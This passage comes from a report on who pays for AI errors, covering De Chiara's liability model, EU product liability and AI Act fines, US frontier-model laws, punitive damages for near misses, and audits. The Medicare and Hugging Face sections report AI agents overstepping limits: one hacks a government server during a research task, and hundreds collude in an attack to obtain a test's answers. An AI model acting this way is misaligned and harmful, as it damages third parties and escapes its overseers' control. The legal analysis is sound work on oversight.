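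De Chiara and colleagues conclude that, where courts can verify that a check was made, operator liability is the best of the three rules only in a narrow range of cases. Checks must be worth making, accuracy must be in the middle range, the operator must have little reputation at stake, and courts must be unable to verify what the check found. The last two conditions may hold quite often. A consulting firm may not lose many clients over another scandal if all its main rivals have had scandals too, and a reviewer's log rarely records what the reviewer noticed.

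### What the results depend on

The case for developer liability rests on the assumption that buyers cannot see how accurate a system is. If they could, the developer would invest the right amount without being liable, and operator liability would be the best rule at every level of accuracy.

Real buyers have some information about accuracy. Anyone can look up how often successive versions of ChatGPT invented legal citations in the tests described earlier, although a firm's own tasks may be harder or easier. Real developers also compete and want repeat customers, whereas the model has a single developer that sells once. The rapid improvement in AI coding tools is probably due more to competition than to fear of damages. The prediction that a developer with no liability spends nothing on accuracy is therefore too strong. If competition already gives developers most of their incentive to improve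 accuracy, the case for keeping the operator liable is stronger than it is in the model.

The model also assumes that victims always recover the full harm. If the architect had to pay for only half of the failures, the expected damages from an innovative design would be $800, less than the $1,000 gain. The architect would then use the design even after finding a hallucination, and so would have no reason to check. Operator liability would lose its main advantage unless courts doubled the damages.

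If the operator and developer split the damages equally, the architect in this example would again expect to pay $800 and would not check. The developer's incentive to invest would be only half as strong as under full developer liability, so accuracy would improve less. With an 80% share of the damages, the architect would check until accuracy reached 0.51.

Both the developer and the operator must also be able to pay damages. A developer that cannot pay has less reason to invest in preventing errors, and an operator that cannot pay has less reason to check the system's output.

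The results so far apply only to acts that are too risky to take without advice. If only 20% of innovative designs failed, the architect would use them even without the AI, and would follow a favourable recommendation unchecked whoever was liable. Developer liability would then not reduce checking and would still encourage investment, so it is the better rule however accurate the AI is. The same may often be true for AI advice on routine, low-risk decisions.

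### Disclaimers and indemnities

Operators and developers can also shift the cost of errors to each other by contract, which the model mostly leaves out. Some developers disclaim responsibility by acknowledging that their systems make mistakes and telling users to verify the output. Others offer an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's legal losses. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over material its AI software generates. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise attracts customers and commits Microsoft to spend more on avoiding infringement.

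A developer that covers copyright claims but tells users to check the facts may be dividing the work sensibly. A customer can look up a date or a court case, but can hardly compare a paragraph or a piece of code with everything ever published. The developer chose the training data and can filter the output, so it is probably the least-cost avoider for copyright. The case for leaving factual errors to users is weaker when no ordinary user could find them.

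A disclaimer costs the developer almost nothing, but it may not protect the developer from every claim, because it is an agreement with the customer and the person harmed is often someone else. Some laws also limit disclaimers. Under Europe's revised product liability rules, for example, a producer cannot contract out of its liability to victims. In the Munich case, Google had defamed a publisher, and the court rejected its argument that users know to check AI answers. But the court noted that the summaries contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might have helped Google's defence somewhat.

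Air Canada also raised a contractual defence based on the terms of its domestic tariff. It never gave the tribunal a copy of those terms, so Rivers did not have to decide whether they would have protected the airline.

The operator's incentive to check depends on who bears the loss in the end. If Curia Consulting had agreed to cover all of the clinic's losses, the clinic would have had little more reason to test its chatbot than the architect has when the developer is liable. An indemnity that applied only if the clinic had tested the chatbot would work like the third rule, and the two firms would have to agree in advance on what counts as proof of a test. They could, for instance, list 200 questions about the doctors, prices and treatments, and require the clinic to keep the chatbot's answers and correct any wrong ones before the chatbot went online.

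## Europe's product liability rules and AI Act fines

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive entitles people to compensation when defective software injures them or damages their property. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems, and regulators can fine developers and operators that fail to provide it, even if nobody was harmed. For now, neither law covers most of the errors in the earlier cases, because the directive excludes purely financial losses and the oversight duties do not start until December 2027.

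### Who pays for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a law from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or online, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Liability is strict, but a victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

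Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a developer is not liable for every error. A system that misses one tumour in a hundred might meet that standard if doctors miss more. Until courts decide how many errors the public should expect, developers can only guess how accurate a system has to be. They cannot avoid liability just by telling users to check the output, because under the directive's recitals, which explain its rules, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

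An operator also counts as a manufacturer if it builds a system for its own use, puts its own name on someone else's system, or substantially modifies a system and then uses it. A hospital that only buys a diagnostic system is not a manufacturer. If a defect makes the system miss a tumour and the hospital's doctor approves the result without looking at the scan, the developer still owes the patient full compensation. De Chiara and colleagues model a similar form of developer liability and find that operators stop checking under it. The hospital still has some reason to check, because patients can sue it under national negligence law.

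Developers remain liable for defects that appear later through updates or machine learning, as long as they control the software. They escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence does not depend on what the developer itself knew, so a developer cannot use it just because it never tested the system. Finland denies manufacturers this defence and will continue to do so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws by the law firm Reed Smith.

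### The gap for financial losses

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, and companies cannot claim. Someone with a qualifying injury can also recover the resulting financial losses, but financial loss without any injury or damage (pure economic loss) is not covered. Neither is discrimination or a breach of privacy on its own. A person who loses a year's wages because faulty hiring software rejected them therefore cannot claim those wages from the manufacturer, although they could if they had lost them through an injury caused by a faulty medical device.

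Invented citations fall into this gap because they injure nobody, though they may waste hours of the opponent's time and lose the client a case. Even if a citation did cause an injury, the developer could argue that it is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot may be different, since the software that generates the false text is itself a product, but no court has yet had the chance to decide this under the new directive.

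The directive also doesn't cover most wrongly denied insurance claims. A European patient in van Terheyden's position, left with a $350 bill for a test already done, would get nothing. A patient who had to leave a nursing facility early because of an insurer's software, and then fell and broke a hip, would have an injury the directive covers. If the insurer had built the software for its own use, the insurer would count as the manufacturer. But the patient would still have to show that the software was unsafe and that it caused the fall.

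### How disclosure raises the chance of paying

People harmed by AI errors rarely have the evidence to prove what went wrong. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, including new documents compiled from its records. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a developer gains little by hiding damaging test results.

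The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the claimant proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause harm of that kind. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI system works. The developer can rebut each of these presumptions.

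Suppose a defect in AI software leads to a wrong dose of medicine, and the patient's injury is valued at €100,000. The probabilities in the table are made up. Each is the chance of that step happening if the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Patient suspects the software | 40% | 40% |
| Patient sues | 25% | 50% |
| Court finds a defect | 30% | 60% |
| Court finds that the defect caused the injury | 50% | 80% |
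| Developer pays | 1.5% | 9.6% |

The expected penalty rises from €1,500 to €9,600, though the damages for each successful claim stay the same. Patients have a better chance of winning, so more of them sue. If the odds of a successful claim had not changed, damages would have to reach €640,000 to produce the same expected penalty, and European courts generally limit damages to the victim's loss.

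The new rules do not help patients who never suspect that the software harmed them. Even if every patient who suspected it sued and won, the developer would pay in only 40% of the cases where the software caused harm.

Disclosure may also come too late. The AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A victim, however, has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, and the right to sue generally ends ten years after the product went on sale. An operator could therefore lawfully delete a log before the victim asked for it. The operator is also often not the defendant, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

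### Which countries have passed the new rules

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. If a country misses the deadline, victims generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company.

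The national laws should be nearly identical, because the directive forbids stricter or weaker rules on most points. But Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumption for complex cases. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

AI systems already on the market stay under the old rules until someone substantially modifies them. A major update can count as a new product, so developers that keep improving their systems may come under the new rules fairly soon.

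### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. *Article 14*, which the European Commission has posted online, requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

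The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Operators must also monitor the AI system and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. A rejected applicant would then know that software was involved and could complain to a regulator.

These rules require people to check every output only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before the operator acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt. With other systems, such as hiring software, an employer could train its recruiters and give them the power to overrule the software, but still set quotas that leave them no time to do so. A regulator can easily inspect the training records, but *How to Test for Compliance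 with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective.

The duties also don't cover the two test cases, at least in their usual form. The high-risk list includes AI that helps judges research the law, but not AI that helps lawyers write briefs. It also includes AI that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for health care, and AI that insurers use to assess risk and set prices for health cover. It does not expressly mention private insurers' decisions on individual claims.

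Developers can exempt a system with a listed use if they conclude that it poses no significant risk. New York's law gives employers similar discretion, but the EU's is easier to police because developers must document their reasoning and register the exempt system in an EU database. This gives regulators a list of exemptions to check, though it omits developers that ignore the law.

### When the maximum fine makes checking pay

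The AI Act sets maximum fines as a share of a firm's worldwide annual turnover or as a fixed sum, whichever is higher. The European Union's *Chapter XII*, the Act's penalties chapter, sets the maximum at 7% or €35 million for banned practices and 1% or €7.5 million for misleading a regulator. For breaches of the operator's oversight duties, the maximum is 3% or €15 million, according to the European Union's *Article 99* (2024). Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two figures instead. Since July 2026, the lower figure has also applied to "small mid-caps" (firms that have fewer than 750 employees and meet a limit on turnover or assets), except for banned practices.

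Suppose five firms each use AI to screen 40,000 job applications a year. Checking the AI's output properly costs €15 per application, or €600,000 a year per firm, and a firm that skips the checks breaks its oversight duty. The table shows the yearly chance of a fine above which checking saves each firm money.

| Firm | Maximum fine | Chance needed at the maximum | Chance needed at a tenth of the maximum |
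|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, €20 million turnover | €600,000 | 100% | Checking never pays |
| Small mid-cap, €100 million | €3 million | 20% | Checking never pays |
| Firm with 1,000 employees, €100 million | €15 million | 4% | 40% |
| Large firm, €2 billion | €60 million | 1% | 10% |
| Very large firm, €50 billion | €1.5 billion | 0.04% | 0.4% |

A fine based on turnover is large enough to matter to a big company and seldom more than a small one can pay, but turnover is a poor guide to harm. All five firms screen the same number of people, so skipping the checks could do the same harm at each. If the checks would prevent €36 of harm per application, as in the first section's example, skipping them does €1.44 million of harm a year. With a one-in-ten chance of a fine, the ideal fine is €14.4 million for every firm. The maximum fine is too low for the small firm and the small mid-cap, and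 about a hundred times too high for the very large firm.

The low maximum fine for misleading a regulator can also make lying cheaper than honesty. Suppose a large firm with no oversight expects the full 3% fine if it hands over honest records. If lying adds only 1%, the firm would pay 4% when caught, so lying is cheaper if the chance of being caught is below 75%. The directive handles concealment better, because a developer that withholds evidence faces a presumption against it on the point it wanted to hide.

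### Why nobody has paid a fine for missing oversight

Firms cannot yet be fined for breaching these duties, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement. These delays also suggest that the chance of a fine may be low at first.

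The Act's bans and its rules for general-purpose models already apply. The law firm Orrick's July guide, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), mentions no fine under either. A guide to new rules might leave out old cases, but it would probably mention the first fine under the Act, which would be big news for Orrick's clients.

The postponement also gives developers a reason to release systems early and then avoid major redesigns. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling new copies of it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged. A hiring-software company that released a product in November 2027 could lose the exemption by redesigning it to make fewer errors.

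When enforcement begins, national authorities will supervise most operators. The EU's AI Office will supervise most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It will also supervise AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises and, much as Becker recommended, make firms that broke the rules repay the full cost of the investigation.

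But the AI Office can also close a case without a fine if the firm makes a binding promise to comply. A firm that expects this outcome can save €600,000 a year by skipping checks until an investigation starts, and then promise to begin them. Courts create the same incentive when they are lenient with lawyers who apologise.

Firms that defy the AI Office's orders face daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. *EU AI Act penalties enforcement*, an independent guide, calculates that a firm with €1 billion in annual turnover could owe about €137,000 a day, or €50 million over a year, and calls this arithmetically the largest number in the Act. But a firm can avoid them by obeying the order, so the penalties give it little reason to check AI output before the AI Office intervenes.

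### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have applied to any harm for which national law allows compensation, including discrimination and, in some countries, purely financial losses. It would also have let courts order both developers and operators of high-risk systems to disclose evidence.

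The proposal would also have helped victims prove causation. Suppose an employer runs its hiring software on data the software was not designed to handle. A rejected applicant might be able to prove this, but could hardly prove that the data changed the score. If the employer's action breached a relevant duty and was reasonably likely to have affected the score, the court would have presumed that it did, unless the employer showed otherwise. The applicant would still have had to prove that the score led to the rejection.

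The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it expected no agreement on it. Industry groups had argued that the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Act made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on it, objected that withdrawal would leave legal uncertainty and benefit big technology companies.

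The industry's argument is reasonable for physical injuries, because the Product Liability Directive already provides for disclosure and presumptions against developers. It is much weaker for discrimination and financial losses, which that directive excludes. But the proposal would not have created a right to compensation where national law gave none. German tort law, for instance, generally does not compensate purely financial losses caused by negligence, so easier proof would not have helped many victims there.

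The proposal would have made little difference to invented citations, because a client can already sue a careless lawyer and anyone can prove the mistake by looking up the case. It also had a loophole for wrongful denials. Its recitals excluded harm from a human decision when the AI system had only given advice, on the grounds that a victim can trace such harm to a person. An insurer whose doctors signed each denial in 1.2 seconds could have argued that the doctors, not the software, made the decisions.

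## Fines for the developers of the most advanced AI models

The EU's AI Act ties its largest fines to a company's turnover. Three American states have instead set fixed maximum fines, starting at $1 million, for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. These companies earn a great deal, and a fixed fine matters less to a company the more it earns.

### What the three laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and place most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

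These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident, such as a cyberattack that no human supervises, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and they must report serious incidents. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

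| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (framework and audits from 2028) |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

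A large developer can be fined under these laws if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement about its safety practices, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. Illinois also fines developers that skip the audit. No state fines a developer simply because its model caused harm, so one could follow every rule, release a model that causes a disaster and owe nothing under these laws.

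The fine for breaking the framework comes closest to punishing poor testing, but none of the laws sets a minimum amount of testing. A developer that does one week of outside testing risks a fine if it promised two weeks, but probably not if it promised only "appropriate" testing. The fine therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies, warns that many of them are quietly retreating from safety commitments, though they may have reasons other than the fine.

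Developers below the $500 million revenue threshold must also report incidents involving frontier models, but the fines apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue could keep an incident secret without risking a fine under any of the three.

Earlier versions of both laws set higher maximum fines. California lowered the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York amended the RAISE Act to cut both of its maximums by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

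### What $1 million means to a developer

For a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. For larger companies, the share is smaller.

Running automated tests can be cheap. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models through nine tests of general ability for about $40,000. Tests for dangerous abilities also need scarce experts, and developers publish little about what these tests cost. But the largest cost may be the revenue lost when testing delays a release. The last column of the table assumes that a new model would raise revenue by 10% and that testing delays its release by two weeks.

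| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time to earn $1 million | Revenue lost to a two-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | $1.9 million |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes | $19 million |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes | $192 million |

Lost revenue overstates lost profit, because the developer doesn't pay to run the model during those two weeks. Even so, the smallest company in the table could save money by skipping the test and paying the maximum fine, and for the others the fine is very small compared with what they would save.

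A $1 million fine could still be enough to make developers publish documents. Suppose a developer has already done the tests, and writing the risk report would cost $200,000 of staff time. If the chance of the maximum fine is above 20%, publishing the report is cheaper than risking the fine. Only the attorney general can seek these fines, but anyone can see that a report is missing, so the chance could be high if the attorney general chooses to act.

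The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has already accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could spot missing reports from outside the company more easily than it could have spotted a badly run test.

Developers sometimes accept delays that cost more than any of these fines. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). The company had concluded that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and it had just faced a public scandal over a cyberattack. Fear of lawsuits, lost customers or such an attack could explain the pause much better than fear of a $1 million fine.

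### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government agency, the agent found that the Medicare server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file.

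OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 after documenting it, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response when the government made the breach public.

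Australia had no dedicated AI safety law that required OpenAI to report the breach sooner. Its data-breach rules cover personal information, which the agent apparently did not reach. Its hacking offences generally depend on what a person intended, and OpenAI had asked only for research. Information Age mentions no fine. The government set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

The American laws would not have required a report either. They share a definition of a "critical safety incident" with four categories:

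- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

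The first three do not apply because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth probably does not apply either, because the published account describes an agent exploiting a weakness in someone else's server, not deceiving OpenAI.

The table compares the date of the email with the deadline each law would have set if the breach had counted, all three laws had been in force and OpenAI had learned of the breach on 12 August. An email to Services Australia would not have satisfied any of the states.

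| Law | Report due | Days from deadline to email | Maximum fine for a first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 27 August | 14 | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 15 August | 26 | $1 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 15 August | 26 | $1 million |

The total of $3 million is about five hours of sales for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue. The deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident or has enough facts to believe one occurred. OpenAI documented its agent's break-in eight weeks after it happened, and those weeks would not have counted toward the deadlines. A developer that never reviews its agents' past runs may therefore never have to report an incident.

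OpenAI could have faced a fine under SB 53 for a different reason, if it had broken its own framework. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including models that get around oversight. If OpenAI had promised to monitor such agents continuously but hadn't, California could have sought a fine of up to $1 million. But a promise about catastrophic risk might not cover an agent looking up medical spending.

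### A larger attack that nobody had to report

The laws are harder to defend for leaving out a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, than for leaving out the minor Medicare breach. Other OpenAI agents carried out the attack to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. About 1,200 found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the news site Mission Local. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

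A California emergency official told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that three of the law's four categories of reportable incidents do not apply and that the fourth is doubtful. Legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that do harm. The state therefore gets no warning from incidents that reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, which are the most useful for preventing a disaster.

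SB 53 provides for a yearly review, with the first due by January 2027. The review covers only which models and developers are subject to the law, not how the law defines an incident. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his stricter earlier bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 1047 would have allowed fines for violations that did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train,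 a first violation could have brought a fine of $100 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

SB 53 does not prevent claims under other laws. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. The suit could matter more to OpenAI than any fine for a late report.

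### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make developers pay for the risk of disasters too large for any company to compensate. He starts from the judgment-proof problem, which is that developers are not deterred by damages they could never pay. A disaster that killed most people might also leave no court to award damages.

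Weil proposes supplying the missing deterrence earlier, through damages for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. One of his examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial, has trouble finding volunteers and deceives or coerces people into taking part. The participants can sue over their injuries, but the accident also shows that the developer released a system it could not control. Weil would let courts add punitive damages for the larger risk, even if no person acted maliciously or recklessly.

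Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its expected liability is $1 million. Suppose the developer also has a 10% chance of a near miss, an accident that does little damage but reveals the flaw that could cause the disaster. Punitive damages of $990 million for the near miss would add $99 million to the developer's expected liability, making it equal to the expected harm.

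Suppose a two-week test halves both probabilities and costs the developer $19 million, the figure in the earlier table. The test reduces expected liability by $500,000 without punitive damages and by $50 million with them, so the developer runs it only if it faces punitive damages.

The right award is hard to set because nobody knows the chance of a disaster. If it were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the right award would be $9.9 million instead of $990 million, and two juries could easily disagree by that much. But a regulator would need the same estimate to decide how much testing to require, and a $1 million maximum also implies an estimate, even if unintentionally. Courts would at least have a real incident to examine when estimating the chance.

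Existing law is a more immediate obstacle. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the Medicare breach had cost Services Australia $200,000 in staff time, nine times that would be $1.8 million, whereas $990 million would be 4,950 times it. A state legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not override the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Constitution.

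Large awards for near misses would also give developers a reason to hide these incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in its own records and reported it to an agency that apparently had not noticed it. If reporting an incident would cost a developer $990 million and outsiders had a 5% chance of finding it, hiding it would cost $49.5 million on average. Weil's proposal would therefore need a much lower award for developers that report promptly, or a far larger penalty for concealment than the three states impose.

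None of the three states has put Weil's idea into its law. The New York and Illinois acts give nobody a private right to sue, and California lets only its attorney general seek the fines. People who are harmed can still sue under ordinary tort law, which the three acts leave in place.

### Developer liability in the draft SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, a proposed US federal bill, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. In early December it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

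The liability rule fits the Medicare breach quite well, because OpenAI did not intend its agent to hack someone else's server. But if the developer had to pay only for the loss, it might owe about $200,000, less than California's maximum fine for a late report. Whether a foreign agency could use the rule would depend on the final text.

Liability would have a much larger effect than these fines on accidents that do serious damage, because the payment grows with the harm. If an agent shut down a hospital group's computers and caused $300 million in losses, the developer could owe all of it, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53 for failing to follow its framework. Liability still does nothing about disasters that cost more than the developer can pay, which is the problem Weil wants to solve.

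If a customer is running the agent when it goes wrong, making the developer pay would weaken the customer's reason to supervise it, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model. That problem could not have arisen in the Medicare case because OpenAI both developed and operated the agent.

### Outside auditors

Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Starting in 2028, an auditor with access to unredacted documents must examine each large developer every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

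An audit could make the other fines more effective, because the audit report must describe any material failure to follow the framework, and the attorney general receives a copy. Failures that outsiders would never have noticed then become fairly easy to prove. But the auditor assesses whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a vague framework could pass.

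The fine may be too small to ensure that developers get audited. If an audit costs $2 million, a developer could save $1 million by skipping the first one and paying the maximum fine. In the second year the maximum rises to $3 million, and the audit becomes cheaper than the fine. The attorney general might treat the missing report as a separate violation, which would make skipping the audit expensive from the start.

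California dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. An earlier draft required annual outside audits, delayed so that an auditing industry could develop, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* likewise notes that Illinois's start date leaves about a year and a half to train auditors.

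At the federal level, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under a White House accord, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know which standards to apply. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the accord as self-regulatory. A company that broke its promise would mainly risk embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had misled the public.

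DLA Piper (2026) reports that a separate federal proposal would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Licensing could stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor, provided the government withdrew licences from auditors who missed serious problems.

### Would higher stakes do more harm than good?

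Insurers may refuse to cover a risk that they cannot price and that could bankrupt them. A developer facing unlimited liability might then have to abandon a useful model or go ahead uninsured. Weil's near-miss awards would partly solve this problem by replacing a trillion-dollar claim that nobody could pay with a smaller one that a large developer could. But these awards are punitive damages, which California and New York generally forbid insurers to cover, so the developer would have to pay them itself. That preserves its incentive to be careful, though a developer with little money may not pay.

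Large companies can bear these costs more easily than their smaller rivals. A $2 million audit costs 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, and 0.004% for one with $50 billion. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, while FMG Law notes that some industry groups still objected to the audits. The two companies' support could reflect real concern about safety, a wish to burden smaller competitors, or both, though the threshold exempts the smallest companies from the audit.

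Such a threshold would not make sense for Weil's damages, because a start-up that could cause a trillion-dollar disaster is as dangerous as a large company that could. Exempting start-ups would push risky work toward companies with little to lose. Requiring them to show that they could pay the damages would shut some out, including careful ones.

Slower innovation is also a loss to society. If the chance of disaster in the earlier example were one in 100,000, the two-week test would prevent $5 million of expected harm and cost the developer $19 million in revenue. If users lost a similar amount by waiting, society would be better off without the test. But some of that revenue may go to a rival whose model is just as good, in which case users lose little. A developer in a close race may therefore skip a test that would benefit society overall, even if it has to pay for all the harm. A rule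 that made every leading developer run the test would remove much of the pressure to skip it, but a $1 million fine would be too small to enforce the rule.

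## Insurance and its effect on checking

Competition can push firms to skip checks on AI output, just as it pushes AI developers to skip safety tests. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* and forecast that AI companies will come to compete by insuring their results. So far, many American insurers have instead sought to exclude AI from their policies, though a few specialist insurers have begun to sell cover for AI errors.

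### When a firm pays for only part of the risk

In the model, a firm picks the checking budget B that minimises its total cost:

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L

C(B) is what the firm spends on checking. (B has a different meaning here than in the first section, where it stood for the firm's own loss from an error.) L is the amount of work the firm gives to AI, and s(B) is the share of that work the firm checks. τ measures how well the AI's aims match its user's, from 0 to 1. The expected harm from unchecked work is (1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L, and the firm pays for only a share ℓ of it. Catalini and colleagues call ℓ the "priced liability wedge", and it rises with stricter liability, insurance requirements and the risk to the firm's reputation.

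Suppose C(B) = B, s(B) = 1 − exp(−B) and (1 − τ)L = 10. The firm keeps spending on checking until another unit of spending would reduce its liability by less than one unit. That leaves a share 1/(10ℓ) of the work unchecked, or all of it if ℓ is 0.1 or less.

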